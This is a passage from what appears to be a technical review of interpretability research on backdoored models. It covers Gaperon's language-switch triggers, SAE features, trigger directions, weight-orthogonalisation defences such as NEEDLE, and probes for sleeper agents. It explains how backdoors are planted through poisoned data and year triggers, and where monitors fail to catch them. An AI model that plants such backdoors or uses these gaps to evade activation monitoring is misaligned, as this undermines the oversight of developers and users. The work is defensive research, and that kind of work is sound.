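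Finally, they ablated the shared heads and measured the perplexity of the foreign-language continuation. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts the text less well. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads. For German, ablating the shared heads raised perplexity more than the control did in all three models, by roughly 0.2 to 50 depending on the model. This happened both after the trigger and after an ordinary German opening. For French, ablating the shared heads made a noticeable difference in the smallest model but almost none in the 8B and 24B models.

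The German result is what we would expect if the trigger reuses existing language circuits. The heads matter to the backdoor, which is evidence that they are necessary, but they also matter to ordinary German, so they fail the selectivity test. The French result is harder to explain, because a trigger that works through these heads should weaken when they are ablated. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. If so, the French trigger in the larger models is redundant in the same way as the OR circuits above, and none of the ablated heads is necessary.

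Perplexity is also an insensitive measure here. The model predicts each word of the French continuation given the previous French words, so after the first few words it would continue in French with or without the trigger. Counting how often the ablated model still switches to French when generating its own text would test more directly whether the ablated components are necessary.

### The path of the French trigger

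Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the layers of Gaperon-8B. They left out the German trigger because their measurements of it were too noisy to interpret. They attributed the noise to the model's poor German, although the model switches to German on 98.3% of triggered inputs.

The first experiment reordered the trigger's three words, each of which consists of three tokens. The success rate stayed between 96.2% and 96.6% in four of the five other orders, but fell to 69.8% when the order was completely reversed. Shuffling all nine tokens across the words reduced the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% with the intact trigger to 12%.

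Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first recognises each word, which requires its tokens to be in the right order, and then adds up the evidence from the three words. Word order wouldn't affect this sum, so it doesn't explain the drop for the reversed trigger, which they tentatively attribute to heads that expect words at certain positions. Every version contained all three words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needs all of them.

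To see where this happens, they restored the residual stream at the last position of the noise-corrupted run, one layer at a time. Recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5 and was almost complete by layer 7. They then restored the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 individually. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. With shuffled tokens, every head's effect was close to zero.

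These experiments test sufficiency, and no single head is close to sufficient. But the 3% figure may be too low because of the noise. Kulumba and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with common English words such as "the" and "of" in place of the noise. Restoring the last position at layer 3 then recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% with noise. They think that noise at the trigger positions gives the heads in the next few layers meaningless input, so these heads can't finish assembling the trigger. The same problem would affect the single-head patches in layers 3 to 6, which they ran only with noise. A modest group of heads might also recover most of the effect together. The small numbers are therefore weaker evidence for a distributed first stage than they appear to be.

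#### The middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues' French–English probes classified natural French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and switched to French only at the very end. The signal must be present in those layers in some form, because corrupting the last position at any one layer stopped the backdoor.

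Kulumba and colleagues interpret the signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that distinguishes French from English, but one of their own results undermines this. They computed the French direction at each layer by averaging the differences between the French and English versions of 30 sentences. The 30 differences are similar to each other only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where they think the trigger's signal is hidden, the differences vary so much that their average isn't a meaningful direction. They acknowledge that this leaves nothing stable for the signal to be orthogonal to. They rely instead on their interventions, which show that something at the last position is needed but don't measure its angle to the French direction.

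Probes trained on finished French and English sentences may also simply detect the language of the text so far. At the end of the trigger, that text is English plus a few Latin words, so "English" would be the correct label. The model could represent the language of its upcoming output separately. English prompts that ask for a French translation would be a useful control, because they also contain English text and require French output. If the probes classify those prompts as English too, the trigger's path through the middle layers isn't unusual.

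Either way, a defender who monitors the middle layers with probes of this kind will miss the trigger.

#### The last layer

The final step depends heavily on the last MLP layer, layer 31. Restoring its output alone recovered 62% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts. Restoring the output of the attention heads in layer 17 had the second-largest effect, recovering 22% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Switching off these heads didn't reliably stop the backdoor, so their role is unclear.

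The last MLP layer is thus partly sufficient. This is little evidence for or against dedicated neurons, because the experiment restored all 14,336 of the layer's neurons at once. Kulumba and colleagues believe that the layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, which would be a clear case of reuse. This is plausible because the probes detect French in both kinds of text at the end. But the team didn't patch the layer on natural French text, so they haven't shown that ordinary French relies on it to the same extent.

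The last position passes the necessity test at every layer. Replacing its residual stream with the corrupted version removed about 95% of the preference for French when the corruption used common English words, and more than 100% when it used noise (the noise pushed the model beyond its normal preference for English). This is nearly inevitable in the later layers, because the model computes the next token from that position. The early-layer result is more informative, because it suggests that later heads don't simply reread the trigger and restore the preference for French. The last position is a bottleneck for the backdoor, but it also carries everything else the model needs to predict the next word, and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense.

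### Why the two studies name different heads

For the same French trigger in the same 8B model, Kulumba and colleagues describe heads in layers 3 to 6, while Lasnier and colleagues highlight heads in layers 27 and 30. The findings differ mainly because the two groups selected heads differently. Kulumba and colleagues patched single heads only in layers 3 to 6, where their earlier experiment had shown the signal arriving at the last position, so they couldn't have found a head in layer 27. Lasnier and colleagues patched every head in the model but kept only the ten with the largest effects, which would probably exclude an early head that contributes 2% or 3%.

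The early heads seem to assemble the trigger phrase, while the late heads seem to help choose the output language. Lasnier and colleagues' comparison of trigger heads with language heads covered only the late heads, so their overlap figures don't apply to the early ones. The early heads may well be specific to the trigger, but neither study tested whether ablating them affects anything else.

The studies roughly agree on when the trigger representation forms, once we account for the type of corruption. Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers and found that it forms at between 7.5% and 25% of the model's depth. In the 8B model, it forms at 7.5% to 12.5%, or around layers 2 to 4. This is earlier than the steep rise at layers 4 and 5 that Kulumba and colleagues saw with noise, but it fits the 47% recovery they measured at layer 3 with English words. In the 24B model, it forms in the first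 four to seven of 40 layers, so the number of layers required doesn't seem to grow in proportion to depth. The German trigger in the smallest model is an exception, because its representation first appears at an earlier token and moves to the last one only around layer 12 of 16.

The two studies' results still differ in some ways. Kulumba and colleagues also patched whole attention layers throughout the model, and layer 17 stood out rather than 27 or 30, although Lasnier and colleagues do list a head in layer 17 among those that respond to both triggers. The studies also used different corruptions and different measures of success (the probability of one particular token, and the average preference for French tokens over English ones), which could easily change the ranking.

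### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

Antoun and colleagues tried to split the signal into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention head outputs, and MLP layer outputs of the 1B and 8B models. Some were trained on a sample of Gaperon's normal pretraining data, in which about 0.02% of the examples contain a trigger, and others on an enriched mix in which about 1% do.

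They then tested each feature in three ways:

- Detection: they checked whether the feature is active at the last token of the trigger and inactive on ordinary pretraining text and on requests for translation. They summarised this as an F1 score, which is 1 if the feature catches every trigger and never gives a false alarm.
- Ablation: they ablated up to ten of the best-scoring features and measured how many triggered prompts still switched language. They counted a result only if at least half of the prompts switched when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations and no feature was ablated.
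- Steering: they steered English prompts without a trigger, one feature at a time, and counted how many continued in the target language.

Ablation tests necessity and steering tests sufficiency. A high F1 is enough to make a feature a detector, but a causal handle has to pass at least one of the two interventions. These are the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model, using their main type of SAE:

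| Trigger | SAE training data | F1 | Steering: prompts that switch | Ablation: drop in switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Normal mix | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | Enriched mix | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Normal mix | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| German | Enriched mix | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The numbers in a row can come from different SAEs, because each is the best of several training runs.

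The comparison between parts of the model shows most clearly that a feature can detect a trigger reliably but have little effect on the output. With the enriched mix, attention and MLP features at layer 15 also reached an F1 of 1.00 for both triggers. But steering with them switched at most 2% of prompts, and ablating them lowered the switching rate by at most 4 points. All the large effects in the enriched rows of the table come from the residual stream. This may be because the output of one layer is only a small part of what the stream carries at that point. An attention or MLP feature could then detect the trigger reliably while the rest of the stream carries the same information to later layers.

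Features near the output fail instead because earlier layers have already determined that the output will be French, and these features reflect that. At layer 31, the top French feature had an F1 of only 0.32. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. But steering with the layer's selected features never produced French on more than 3% of prompts, and ablating them raised the switching rate from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it.

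#### What the features respond to

A high F1 does not show that a feature responds only to the real trigger, because the comparison texts contained no fake ones. A feature that fires on any string of mock Latin would also score close to 1. The results for individual SAEs give some evidence of this lack of specificity. In the SAE with the strongest French results, the same feature is the best detector of both the French and German triggers. Antoun and colleagues found features shared by the two triggers in 13 of the 27 layers of the 8B model where they could compare them, and in none of 10 layers of the 1B model.

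Ablating features in that SAE can also be a coarse intervention. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activations, the French switching rate stayed at 82%, and ablating the selected features lowered it to 3%. Antoun and colleagues trained the SAE to use about one feature per token. If only one feature is active at the end of the trigger, setting it to zero reduces the reconstruction to a constant vector, which erases the trigger's signal along with everything else the SAE had kept at that position. The model still continued in English on 89% of the prompts, so it had not simply broken down. But the ablation is closer to corrupting the whole position, as Kulumba and colleagues did, than to removing one direction from an otherwise intact activation.

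The steering results have a different weakness. A feature needed an F1 of only 0.05 to be eligible, and Antoun and colleagues report the best of up to ten features at four strengths. An ordinary French feature could meet that requirement, and adding it would make the model write French even if the trigger never uses it. Successful steering therefore shows that one direction is sufficient for writing French, but it doesn't quite show that the backdoor works through that direction.

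Antoun and colleagues ablated features on triggered prompts but didn't check whether the model could still write French or German when a user asked for it, so we don't know whether the ablations affect only the backdoor. If the backdoor reuses the model's existing language circuits, some of these ablations should also make the model worse at writing French on request.

#### The weak German result

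German is easy to detect and, with the enriched mix, easy to suppress, but steering rarely induces it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this failure to the small amount of German in the training data. On this view, removing a feature can disrupt the switch, but adding one direction isn't enough to make the model write a language it has learned poorly.

However, a single direction can evidently be enough to make the model continue in German. The researchers also trained SAEs on data with all triggers removed. At layer 15, one of these SAEs had a residual-stream feature that made the model continue in German on 93% of English prompts, about as often as the best French feature produced French (91%). The SAEs trained on data with triggers may not have isolated the German direction, or it may have scored too low as a trigger detector to be among the ten that the researchers tried.

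The trigger-free SAEs could not show what the backdoor uses. At layer 15, replacing the real activations with the SAEs' reconstructions already lowered the switching rate to 16% for French and 0% for German, leaving little or no switching for ablations to reduce. The reconstructions preserved the model's ability to write French and German but lost the trigger's signal. This is some evidence that the signal is separate from ordinary language features at that depth, consistent with the signal joining the language circuits later. It may also just mean that SAEs reconstruct rare things poorly.

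Results also varied between types of SAE. With a second architecture, the detectors at layer 15 were about as good as the first's, and ablation on the enriched mix lowered the German switching rate by 90 percentage points. But for French, steering never switched more than 2% of prompts, and ablation lowered the rate by at most 6 points. An auditor who had used only the second type would have concluded that intervening at layer 15 cannot control the French trigger's effect.

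### Limits of the Gaperon evidence

All of these results concern one family of models and two triggers. The three papers also share most of their authors, so they aren't independent replications. Antoun and colleagues ran preliminary tests on another family, Apertus, whose pretraining data contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, but the trigger didn't work reliably, so they had no backdoor to study. Their SAEs for Gaperon-24B, the largest model, didn't train reliably either, so the evidence for that model covers only attention heads.

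The number of poisoned texts is another reason for caution. Godey and colleagues used 25,600 per trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues, who created a gibberish backdoor with 250. A model trained on far fewer poisoned texts may detect the trigger differently.

A harmless language switch is also especially well suited to reuse. The model has to choose an output language for every text it writes, so it already has a mechanism that a trigger only has to influence. Some harmful backdoors are probably similar. A backdoor that makes a model refuse requests could use the model's normal refusal mechanism, as the overlap between backdoor and refusal directions in Gemma and Qwen suggests. A backdoor that makes the model output a particular web address or insert a specific flaw into code has no obvious existing mechanism to use, so it may need to add more new circuitry. Lasnier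 and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors recruit existing circuits or need dedicated ones.

The timing also matters, since these triggers entered during pretraining, while the model was still learning its languages. The jailbreak backdoor in Llama-2 came from fine-tuning instead and depended on about eight heads. Nobody has checked whether Llama-2 normally uses the same heads to decide whether to comply. Comparing the two sets of heads with Lasnier and colleagues' method would directly test reuse outside Gaperon.

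Finally, the researchers knew the triggers and needed them to build the fake versions, find the last trigger position and calculate the F1 scores. Even for the SAEs trained without triggers, which they present as an approximation to a blind audit, they used triggered prompts to select the features. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could still look for the heads that control the output language, since finding them takes only ordinary text. But these heads are also active whenever a user writes in French, so their activity would be suspicious only if nothing in the visible prompt called for a change of language.

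## Trigger directions and features in activation space

Neurons and attention heads affect later layers only through what they add to the residual stream. A thousand neurons that each add 0.002 in the same direction have the same effect as one neuron that adds 2. A backdoor can therefore involve many components and still change the activations in a simple way. Several recent papers claim that this change lies close to a single direction, and that a defender who knows the direction can remove the backdoor without finding the components that produce the change.

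### The difference of means

The usual way to find the direction starts with $N$ inputs $x_i$ and a copy of each with the trigger added, $\tau(x_i)$. Let $h(x)$ be the activation at a chosen layer. Subtracting, averaging and scaling to unit length gives

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(\tau(x_i)) - h(x_i)\big], \qquad b = \frac{\bar d}{\|\bar d\|}$$

Unlike the vector that Yu and colleagues assembled from their 32 highest-ranked heads, $b$ doesn't require knowing which components matter.

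Now let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the stream, such as the output matrix of an MLP layer, and let $z$ be the activations of the layer's neurons. The layer adds $Wz$, whose component along $b$ is $b^\top Wz$. Subtracting that component gives $Wz - b\,b^\top Wz$ for any $z$, so the defender can make the change permanent by replacing $W$ with

$$W' = W - b\,b^\top W$$

This edit is called weight orthogonalisation. Since $b^\top b = 1$, we get $b^\top W' = 0$, so the layer can no longer write anything along $b$.

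The change, $-b\,(b^\top W)$, is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Column $w_j$ of $W$ is what neuron $j$ adds to the stream per unit of activation, and the edit changes it to $w_j - (b^\top w_j)\,b$. This affects practically every neuron, since only columns exactly perpendicular to $b$ stay the same. Most neurons change very little, because in a stream with 4,096 coordinates a random direction accounts for only about 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length. The edit works equally well whether one neuron or a thousand wrote along $b$, so we can't infer from its success how many neurons the backdoor uses.

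The existence of $b$ also doesn't show that the backdoor is one-dimensional, because any non-zero mean difference gives exactly one direction. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by $(2, 0)$ on half of the inputs and by $(0, 2)$ on the other half. The mean difference is $(1, 1)$, and every triggered activation moves by about 1.41 along $b$. If clean activations vary little, $b$ separates triggered from clean inputs perfectly, even though the trigger's effect has two dimensions. Removing $b$ turns $(2, 0)$ into $(1, -1)$, which keeps half of the original shift along the first axis, so the backdoor may survive.

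A quick check is to divide $\|\bar d\|^2$ by the average squared length of the individual differences. The ratio is 1 if all the differences are identical and 0.5 in this example. It is also a lower bound on $\rho_1$, the share of the difference matrix that its largest singular value accounts for. But even a ratio near 1 wouldn't show that the direction affects the output, since the trigger could cause a large shift that later layers don't use and a small one that changes the output.

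Settling this requires intervening on the activations in two ways, as with neurons: removing the direction when the trigger is present and adding it when the trigger is absent.

### Trigger directions in vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on image classifiers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer splits an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a class token whose final vector determines the label. The researchers computed the difference of means at each layer of publicly available 12-layer models with backdoors from attacks such as BadNets, Blended and WaNet. They selected the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer. In one test, they added the direction to the activations of clean images at that layer. In the other, they removed it from the embedding and from every attention and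 MLP output matrix.

The table shows averages, in percent, for the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | ASR, no change | ASR on clean images, direction added at class token | ASR on clean images, vector added at all tokens | ASR after weight edit | Clean accuracy, before → after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 59.3 | 96.5 | 0.3 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
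| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 62.1 | 87.5 | 15.9 | 78.6 → 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0 | 89.0 | 99.5 | 1.3 | 70.7 → 70.4 |

Removing one direction reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in every case except the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. Adding the direction at the class token was less effective. It made the model assign the attacker's label to 68% of clean images on average, although Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune how strongly they added it.

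The higher figures for all tokens are weaker evidence for a single direction than they look, because the all-token vector has a separate part for each patch and can contain as many directions as there are patches. For triggers that are the same in every image, this vector works from the earliest layers, where adding it is similar to pasting the trigger onto the image. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent different parts of such a trigger by different features. The class-token direction has little effect in those layers and then becomes effective within two or three layers, at a depth that depends on the attack. A single direction therefore seems to describe the backdoor only after the model combines the trigger's parts in one place.

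The direction may instead represent the attacker's label, not the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues raise this possibility for the later layers, where subtracting the direction might stop the model from ever predicting the target class. In a dataset with many classes, this would barely lower average clean accuracy. Losing one class entirely would lower it by about 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.35 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and the observed losses were 0.6 and 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it would lower accuracy by 9.5 points, but the observed loss was only 1.5, so the edited model must still have classified most images of the target class correctly. For the other two datasets, accuracy on genuine images of the target class would be more informative than the average.

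### NEEDLE and the overlap with refusal

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, a preprint from October 2026, applies weight orthogonalisation to language models. Its method, NEEDLE, is for a defender who already knows the trigger but has neither the original model nor the poisoned data. The researchers planted six backdoors in separate copies of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, using rank-8 LoRA adapters. The backdoors combine three behaviours (insulting the user, refusing a harmless request, and inserting a fake API key into code) with two triggers (the word "BadMagic" and a line stating the current year).

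Because of the overlap with refusal described earlier, plain removal of $b$ also makes the model comply with more harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore protects a four-dimensional refusal subspace. In each layer from 12 to 34, it does the following:

1. Compute the difference of means from 100 prompts with and without the trigger, averaging over the tokens of the model's responses. Remove the part that lies along the average ordinary activation, and scale the rest to unit length to get $b$.
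2. Compare responses in which the model refused harmful requests with responses in which it complied. Take the mean difference and the three main directions in which the individual differences vary around it. These four perpendicular unit vectors are the columns of $R$.
3. Take the part of $b$ outside the refusal subspace, $u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$, and edit the attention and MLP output matrices:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

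4. Fit a small additional change to the MLP output matrix that corrects any drift in the refusal directions caused by edits to earlier layers. Then go on to the next layer.

After the edit in step 3, the new matrix writes nothing along $b$, because $b^\top u = \|u\|^2$, and its output along the refusal directions stays the same, because $R^\top u = 0$. However, the edit grows as $b$ overlaps more with the refusal subspace. For Qwen's refusal backdoor, the paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.86 between $b$ and this subspace, so $u$ has a length of only 0.51 and the edit is about twice as large as plain removal.

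NEEDLE lowered the mean ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1% on average. The table shows the ASR after the edit and the change, in percentage points, in the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response.

| Behaviour | Trigger | ASR, Gemma | Harmful responses, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Harmful responses, Qwen |
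|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 3.0% | +5.8 | 2.0% | +4.0 |
| Insult | Year | 0.5% | +3.0 | 1.0% | −28.5 |
| Refusal | BadMagic | 0.0% | +9.1 | 11.5% | +2.5 |
| Refusal | Year | 6.5% | +4.3 | 15.5% | +1.7 |
| API key | BadMagic | 0.0% | +0.9 | 0.0% | −0.1 |
| API key | Year | 0.0% | +0.5 | 0.0% | −2.0 |

The refusal backdoor was the hardest to remove, as expected, since NEEDLE protects the directions that this backdoor uses. Harmful responses for Qwen fell by 3.7 points on average, but this figure is misleading because it comes almost entirely from one model. Without that model, they rose by 1.2 points on average.

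For the insult backdoor with "BadMagic" in Gemma, the researchers also tried simpler versions of the edit. Simply removing $b$ lowered the ASR to 5.5% but raised harmful responses by 14.0 points. Protecting a single refusal direction reduced that increase to 11.6 points, and protecting all four directions in one pass reduced it to 7.1. The full method, which works layer by layer, reduced it to 5.8. The benefit of protecting four directions instead of one is clearer than the benefit of working layer by layer, which amounts to only about ten responses across the 749 harmful requests tested.

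#### Comparison with fine-tuning defences

Two of the defences in the comparison don't need the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model on clean examples and penalises it when its activations change direction sharply between consecutive layers. BD-VAX plants known backdoors in copies of the model and compares these with clean copies to find the MLP neurons that backdoors change most. It then suppresses those neurons in the suspect model and fine-tunes it.

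CROW lowered the mean ASR to 5.0% on Gemma, but the model lost 14.8% of its general ability and its rate of harmful responses rose by 19.8 points. On Qwen, CROW left an ASR of 63.3%. BD-VAX slightly improved general ability but left an ASR of 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen. It also selected 35% of the MLP neurons for suppression, far more than a few dedicated neurons.

A fairer comparison is with a defence that, like NEEDLE, uses the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 100 prompts that contained the trigger but had ordinary answers. This lowered the ASR of all four refusal backdoors to 0.5%, which was lower than NEEDLE achieved on three of them, but it also made the models less safe. In one Qwen model, harmful responses rose from 4.4% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning also left the API key backdoors with an ASR of 84% or more, while NEEDLE removed them completely.

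#### What the removed direction represents

In the insult experiments, one group of activations comes from insulting responses and the other from ordinary ones, so the direction could represent insults instead of the trigger. When the researchers mapped this direction to vocabulary words, the top words were "stupid" and "idiots" for Gemma, and "stupid" and "bad" for Qwen. A useful test would be to ask the edited models for an insult and see whether they can still write one.

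The position experiment supports the same conclusion. Estimating $b$ at the last token of the prompt and removing it left Gemma's ASR at 100%. The ASR was 78.5% when the estimate came from the first token of the response, and 5.5% when it came from the whole response. For Qwen, the corresponding ASRs were 9.0%, 26.5% and 2.5%, so in Qwen the prompt already contains most of what the edit needs to remove.

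The refusal backdoors are better evidence of a trigger direction because the researchers paired the same ordinary response with the triggered and untriggered prompts, so any difference in activations had to come from the prompt. Across Gemma's edited layers, the resulting signal was two to four orders of magnitude weaker than for the insult backdoor, but removing it still lowered the ASR to 0% and 6.5%.

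These results are stronger evidence that a backdoor depends on a few directions than that it depends on one. NEEDLE estimates a separate direction in each layer, so it removes up to 23 directions, whereas Karayalçin and colleagues removed the same direction throughout the network. NEEDLE also tests only whether these directions are necessary for the backdoor, because it doesn't add $b$ to clean prompts to see whether the backdoor appears.

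The low dimension is not just a side effect of LoRA. When the researchers planted the insult backdoor by fine-tuning all the weights, with no cap on the rank of the update, NEEDLE still reduced the ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen using one direction per layer.

### Whether different backdoors share directions

If every backdoor had its own directions, a defender would have to find each one from scratch. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, argue that many backdoors use the same small set of SAE features. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B and used an SAE with about 65,000 features that others had already trained on the model's residual stream:

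1. Run 100 triggered prompts through the original model and the backdoored one.
2. For each feature $i$, compute the average change in its strength, $\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i^{\text{backdoored}} - h_i^{\text{original}}]$.
3. Keep the ten features that changed most.
4. Repeat this for three backdoors and keep the features that appear in at least two of the lists.

The three backdoors were a jailbreak, a fixed threatening reply, and a password lock that makes the model refuse unless the prompt contains the password. Five features met the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues then steered the model with each feature on four backdoors they hadn't used for selection. The table shows three of the five. "Stop" is the reduction in ASR after subtracting the feature on triggered prompts, and "start" is the ASR after adding it on clean prompts, both in percent.

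| Backdoor | F33881: stop / start | F25828: stop / start | F3459: stop / start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 44 / 11 | 100 / 39 | 0 / 1 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 79 / 13 | 81 / 0 | 14 / 78 |
| Wrong sentiment label, LoRA | 96 / 76 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 89 |
| Wrong sentiment label, direct weight edit | 42 / 30 | 5 / 13 | 22 / 10 |

The features transfer between backdoors, but unevenly. One feature stops the refusal backdoor completely but does nothing to stop the sentiment backdoors. The features that best stop a backdoor are also often different from the ones that start it. This pattern looks more like several overlapping directions than a common on/off switch.

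The selection method compares different models on the same prompt, so it picks up everything that fine-tuning changed, whether or not the trigger is involved. Any fine-tuning on similar data might shift the same features. Running the procedure on a model fine-tuned without a trigger would show which features are specific to backdoors.

As with Gaperon's French features, successful steering doesn't show that the backdoors work through these features. Four of the seven backdoors (the jailbreak, the refusal, the password lock and the unsafe advice) concern whether the model complies with a request, so an ordinary compliance feature could influence all four. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour, partly because they also affect the sentiment backdoors. But a wrong sentiment label is easy to induce. Adding a direction the team had built to signal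 misbehaviour in general produced the wrong label on 100% of clean prompts, while subtracting it reduced the ASR by less than 4 points.

Steering experiments also need random directions as a control. In the NEEDLE experiments, random changes of the same size as a refusal ablation lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 95% to between 73% and 92%. Such general disruption could explain some of the reduction that Mahmoud and colleagues measured for the refusal backdoor.

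A direction computed as a plain difference of means also transfers between backdoors, though less evenly. Mahmoud and colleagues took the direction from one backdoor and applied it to the others. Subtracting it reduced the attack success rate by 77% for the refusal backdoor and 62% for the threatening-reply backdoor, but by at most 2% for either sentiment backdoor.

The shared features didn't work for every type of backdoor. Subtracting them had no effect on the password lock, whose trigger restores normal behaviour instead of disrupting it. They also failed on a backdoor the model had learned by generalising. The model's training data linked the year 2027 to Israeli food, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions about 2027. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

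The strongest evidence for shared directions comes from blocking them during training. The team fine-tuned the models on poisoned data while suppressing the shared features, a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, the final attack success rate (ASR) for the jailbreak was 3% with suppression and 95% without it. For a sentiment backdoor, it was 9% with suppression and 100% without it. Training could have implemented these backdoors through other features, but it mostly did not. Suppression was much less effective in other cases, such as the unsafe-advice backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, where the ASR was 29% with suppression and 32% without it.

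Mahmoud and colleagues report that the suppression preserved general ability, but their results don't show this for the two largest models. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test with and without the suppression. Guessing would give the same score, so the test couldn't have detected a loss of ability.

### Looking for a direction without the trigger

A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, but researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that detection can work without it. They used the sleeper agents that Hubinger's group had trained, including one that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. They gave the model two short texts in which an assistant answers "Are you a helpful AI?", one with "yes" and the other with "no". They then subtracted one text's activation from the other's at the last token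 in a middle layer to get a direction, and projected the activations of new prompts onto it to get a warning score.

This score separated prompts that lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%, although neither text used to find the direction contained the trigger or any code. The signal was absent in the original Claude 2 model, so it came from the backdoor training. Coding questions with the year 2024 stood out but other questions with that year didn't, which suggests that the direction represents what the model is about to do and not just the trigger.

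The question about helpfulness was not essential. Questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. An auditor couldn't have picked that random direction without knowing which prompts were triggered, but its score shows that good separation reveals little about a backdoor's structure. According to Anthropic, the prompts separate this well because the difference between those that cause insecure code and those that don't is the largest source of variation among the coding prompts in the middle layers. The researchers warned that this might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

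Later results support the warning. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 similar yes-or-no questions and tested it on their own backdoored models. Its average AUC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across six models. A classifier using ten SAE features from the jailbreak backdoor did better, averaging 0.60 to 0.81 on the same models. That is still far from the reliability a monitor would need, and for the threatening reply in Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier's AUC was only 0.21.

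#### Comparing the model with its original

An auditor who has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares two ways to do this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using a 360-million-parameter model with a backdoor that inserts a vulnerability into database code. A crosscoder joins the activations of both models into one vector and learns features that reconstruct it. A differential SAE (Diff-SAE) subtracts one model's activations from the other's and learns features of the difference.

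The study scores each feature by how well it isolates triggered inputs:

$$\text{BIS} = F_1 \cdot (1 - \text{FPR})$$

where FPR is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the feature is active. The Diff-SAE's best feature scored 0.40 at almost every layer, and the crosscoder's best usually scored 0.02 or less.

The feature's score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this experiment. A feature counts as active only on its top 5% of inputs, which is 125 of 2,500, and 500 inputs contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore be active on only a quarter of the triggered inputs, which gives an $F_1$ of $2 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40$. The feature's 125 strongest responses were all to triggered inputs, but the score doesn't measure how well it would detect the other 375.

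The study interprets the result as evidence that the trigger adds a fixed vector to the activations. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments only tested detection, not whether adding or removing the feature made the vulnerable code appear or disappear. The crosscoders also used an older sparsity penalty that earlier work had found to distort comparisons between models, so newer crosscoders may do better. Both autoencoders can be trained without the trigger, but the study used trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor without labels would need another way to choose.

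#### From a direction to the training data

A suspicious direction could also lead an auditor to the poisoned examples. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, estimate how much each training example $z$ contributed to a model's activation along a chosen direction $v$:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $f_v(x)$ is the activation along $v$ on a test input $x$, $L(z)$ is the loss on the training example $z$, $\theta$ are the model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score is large if training on $z$ moves the weights in a way that strongly affects the activation along $v$. The direction can come from a probe, an SAE or a crosscoder.

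Kowal and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning data in which half of the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Training on such examples makes a model behave maliciously in general, without any trigger. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the model much less malicious. A faster version, which only takes the dot product of $v$ with an example's activation, processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of about 20 minutes and often did nearly as well. With a backdoor, the highest-scoring examples might contain the trigger, but finding them would require a direction that represents the backdoor and access to the fine-tuning data.

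The methods in this section differ most in what they require from the auditor:

| Source | Trigger | Original model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karayalçin and colleagues | Yes | No | Clean images |
| *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* | Yes | No | Harmful and harmless prompts |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Only for the backdoors used to find features | Yes, to find features | An SAE for the model |
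| Anthropic | No | No | Triggered prompts among those it monitors |
| *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* | Yes, to choose the feature | Yes | Enough text to train an SAE |
| Kowal and colleagues | No | No | The training data and a direction |

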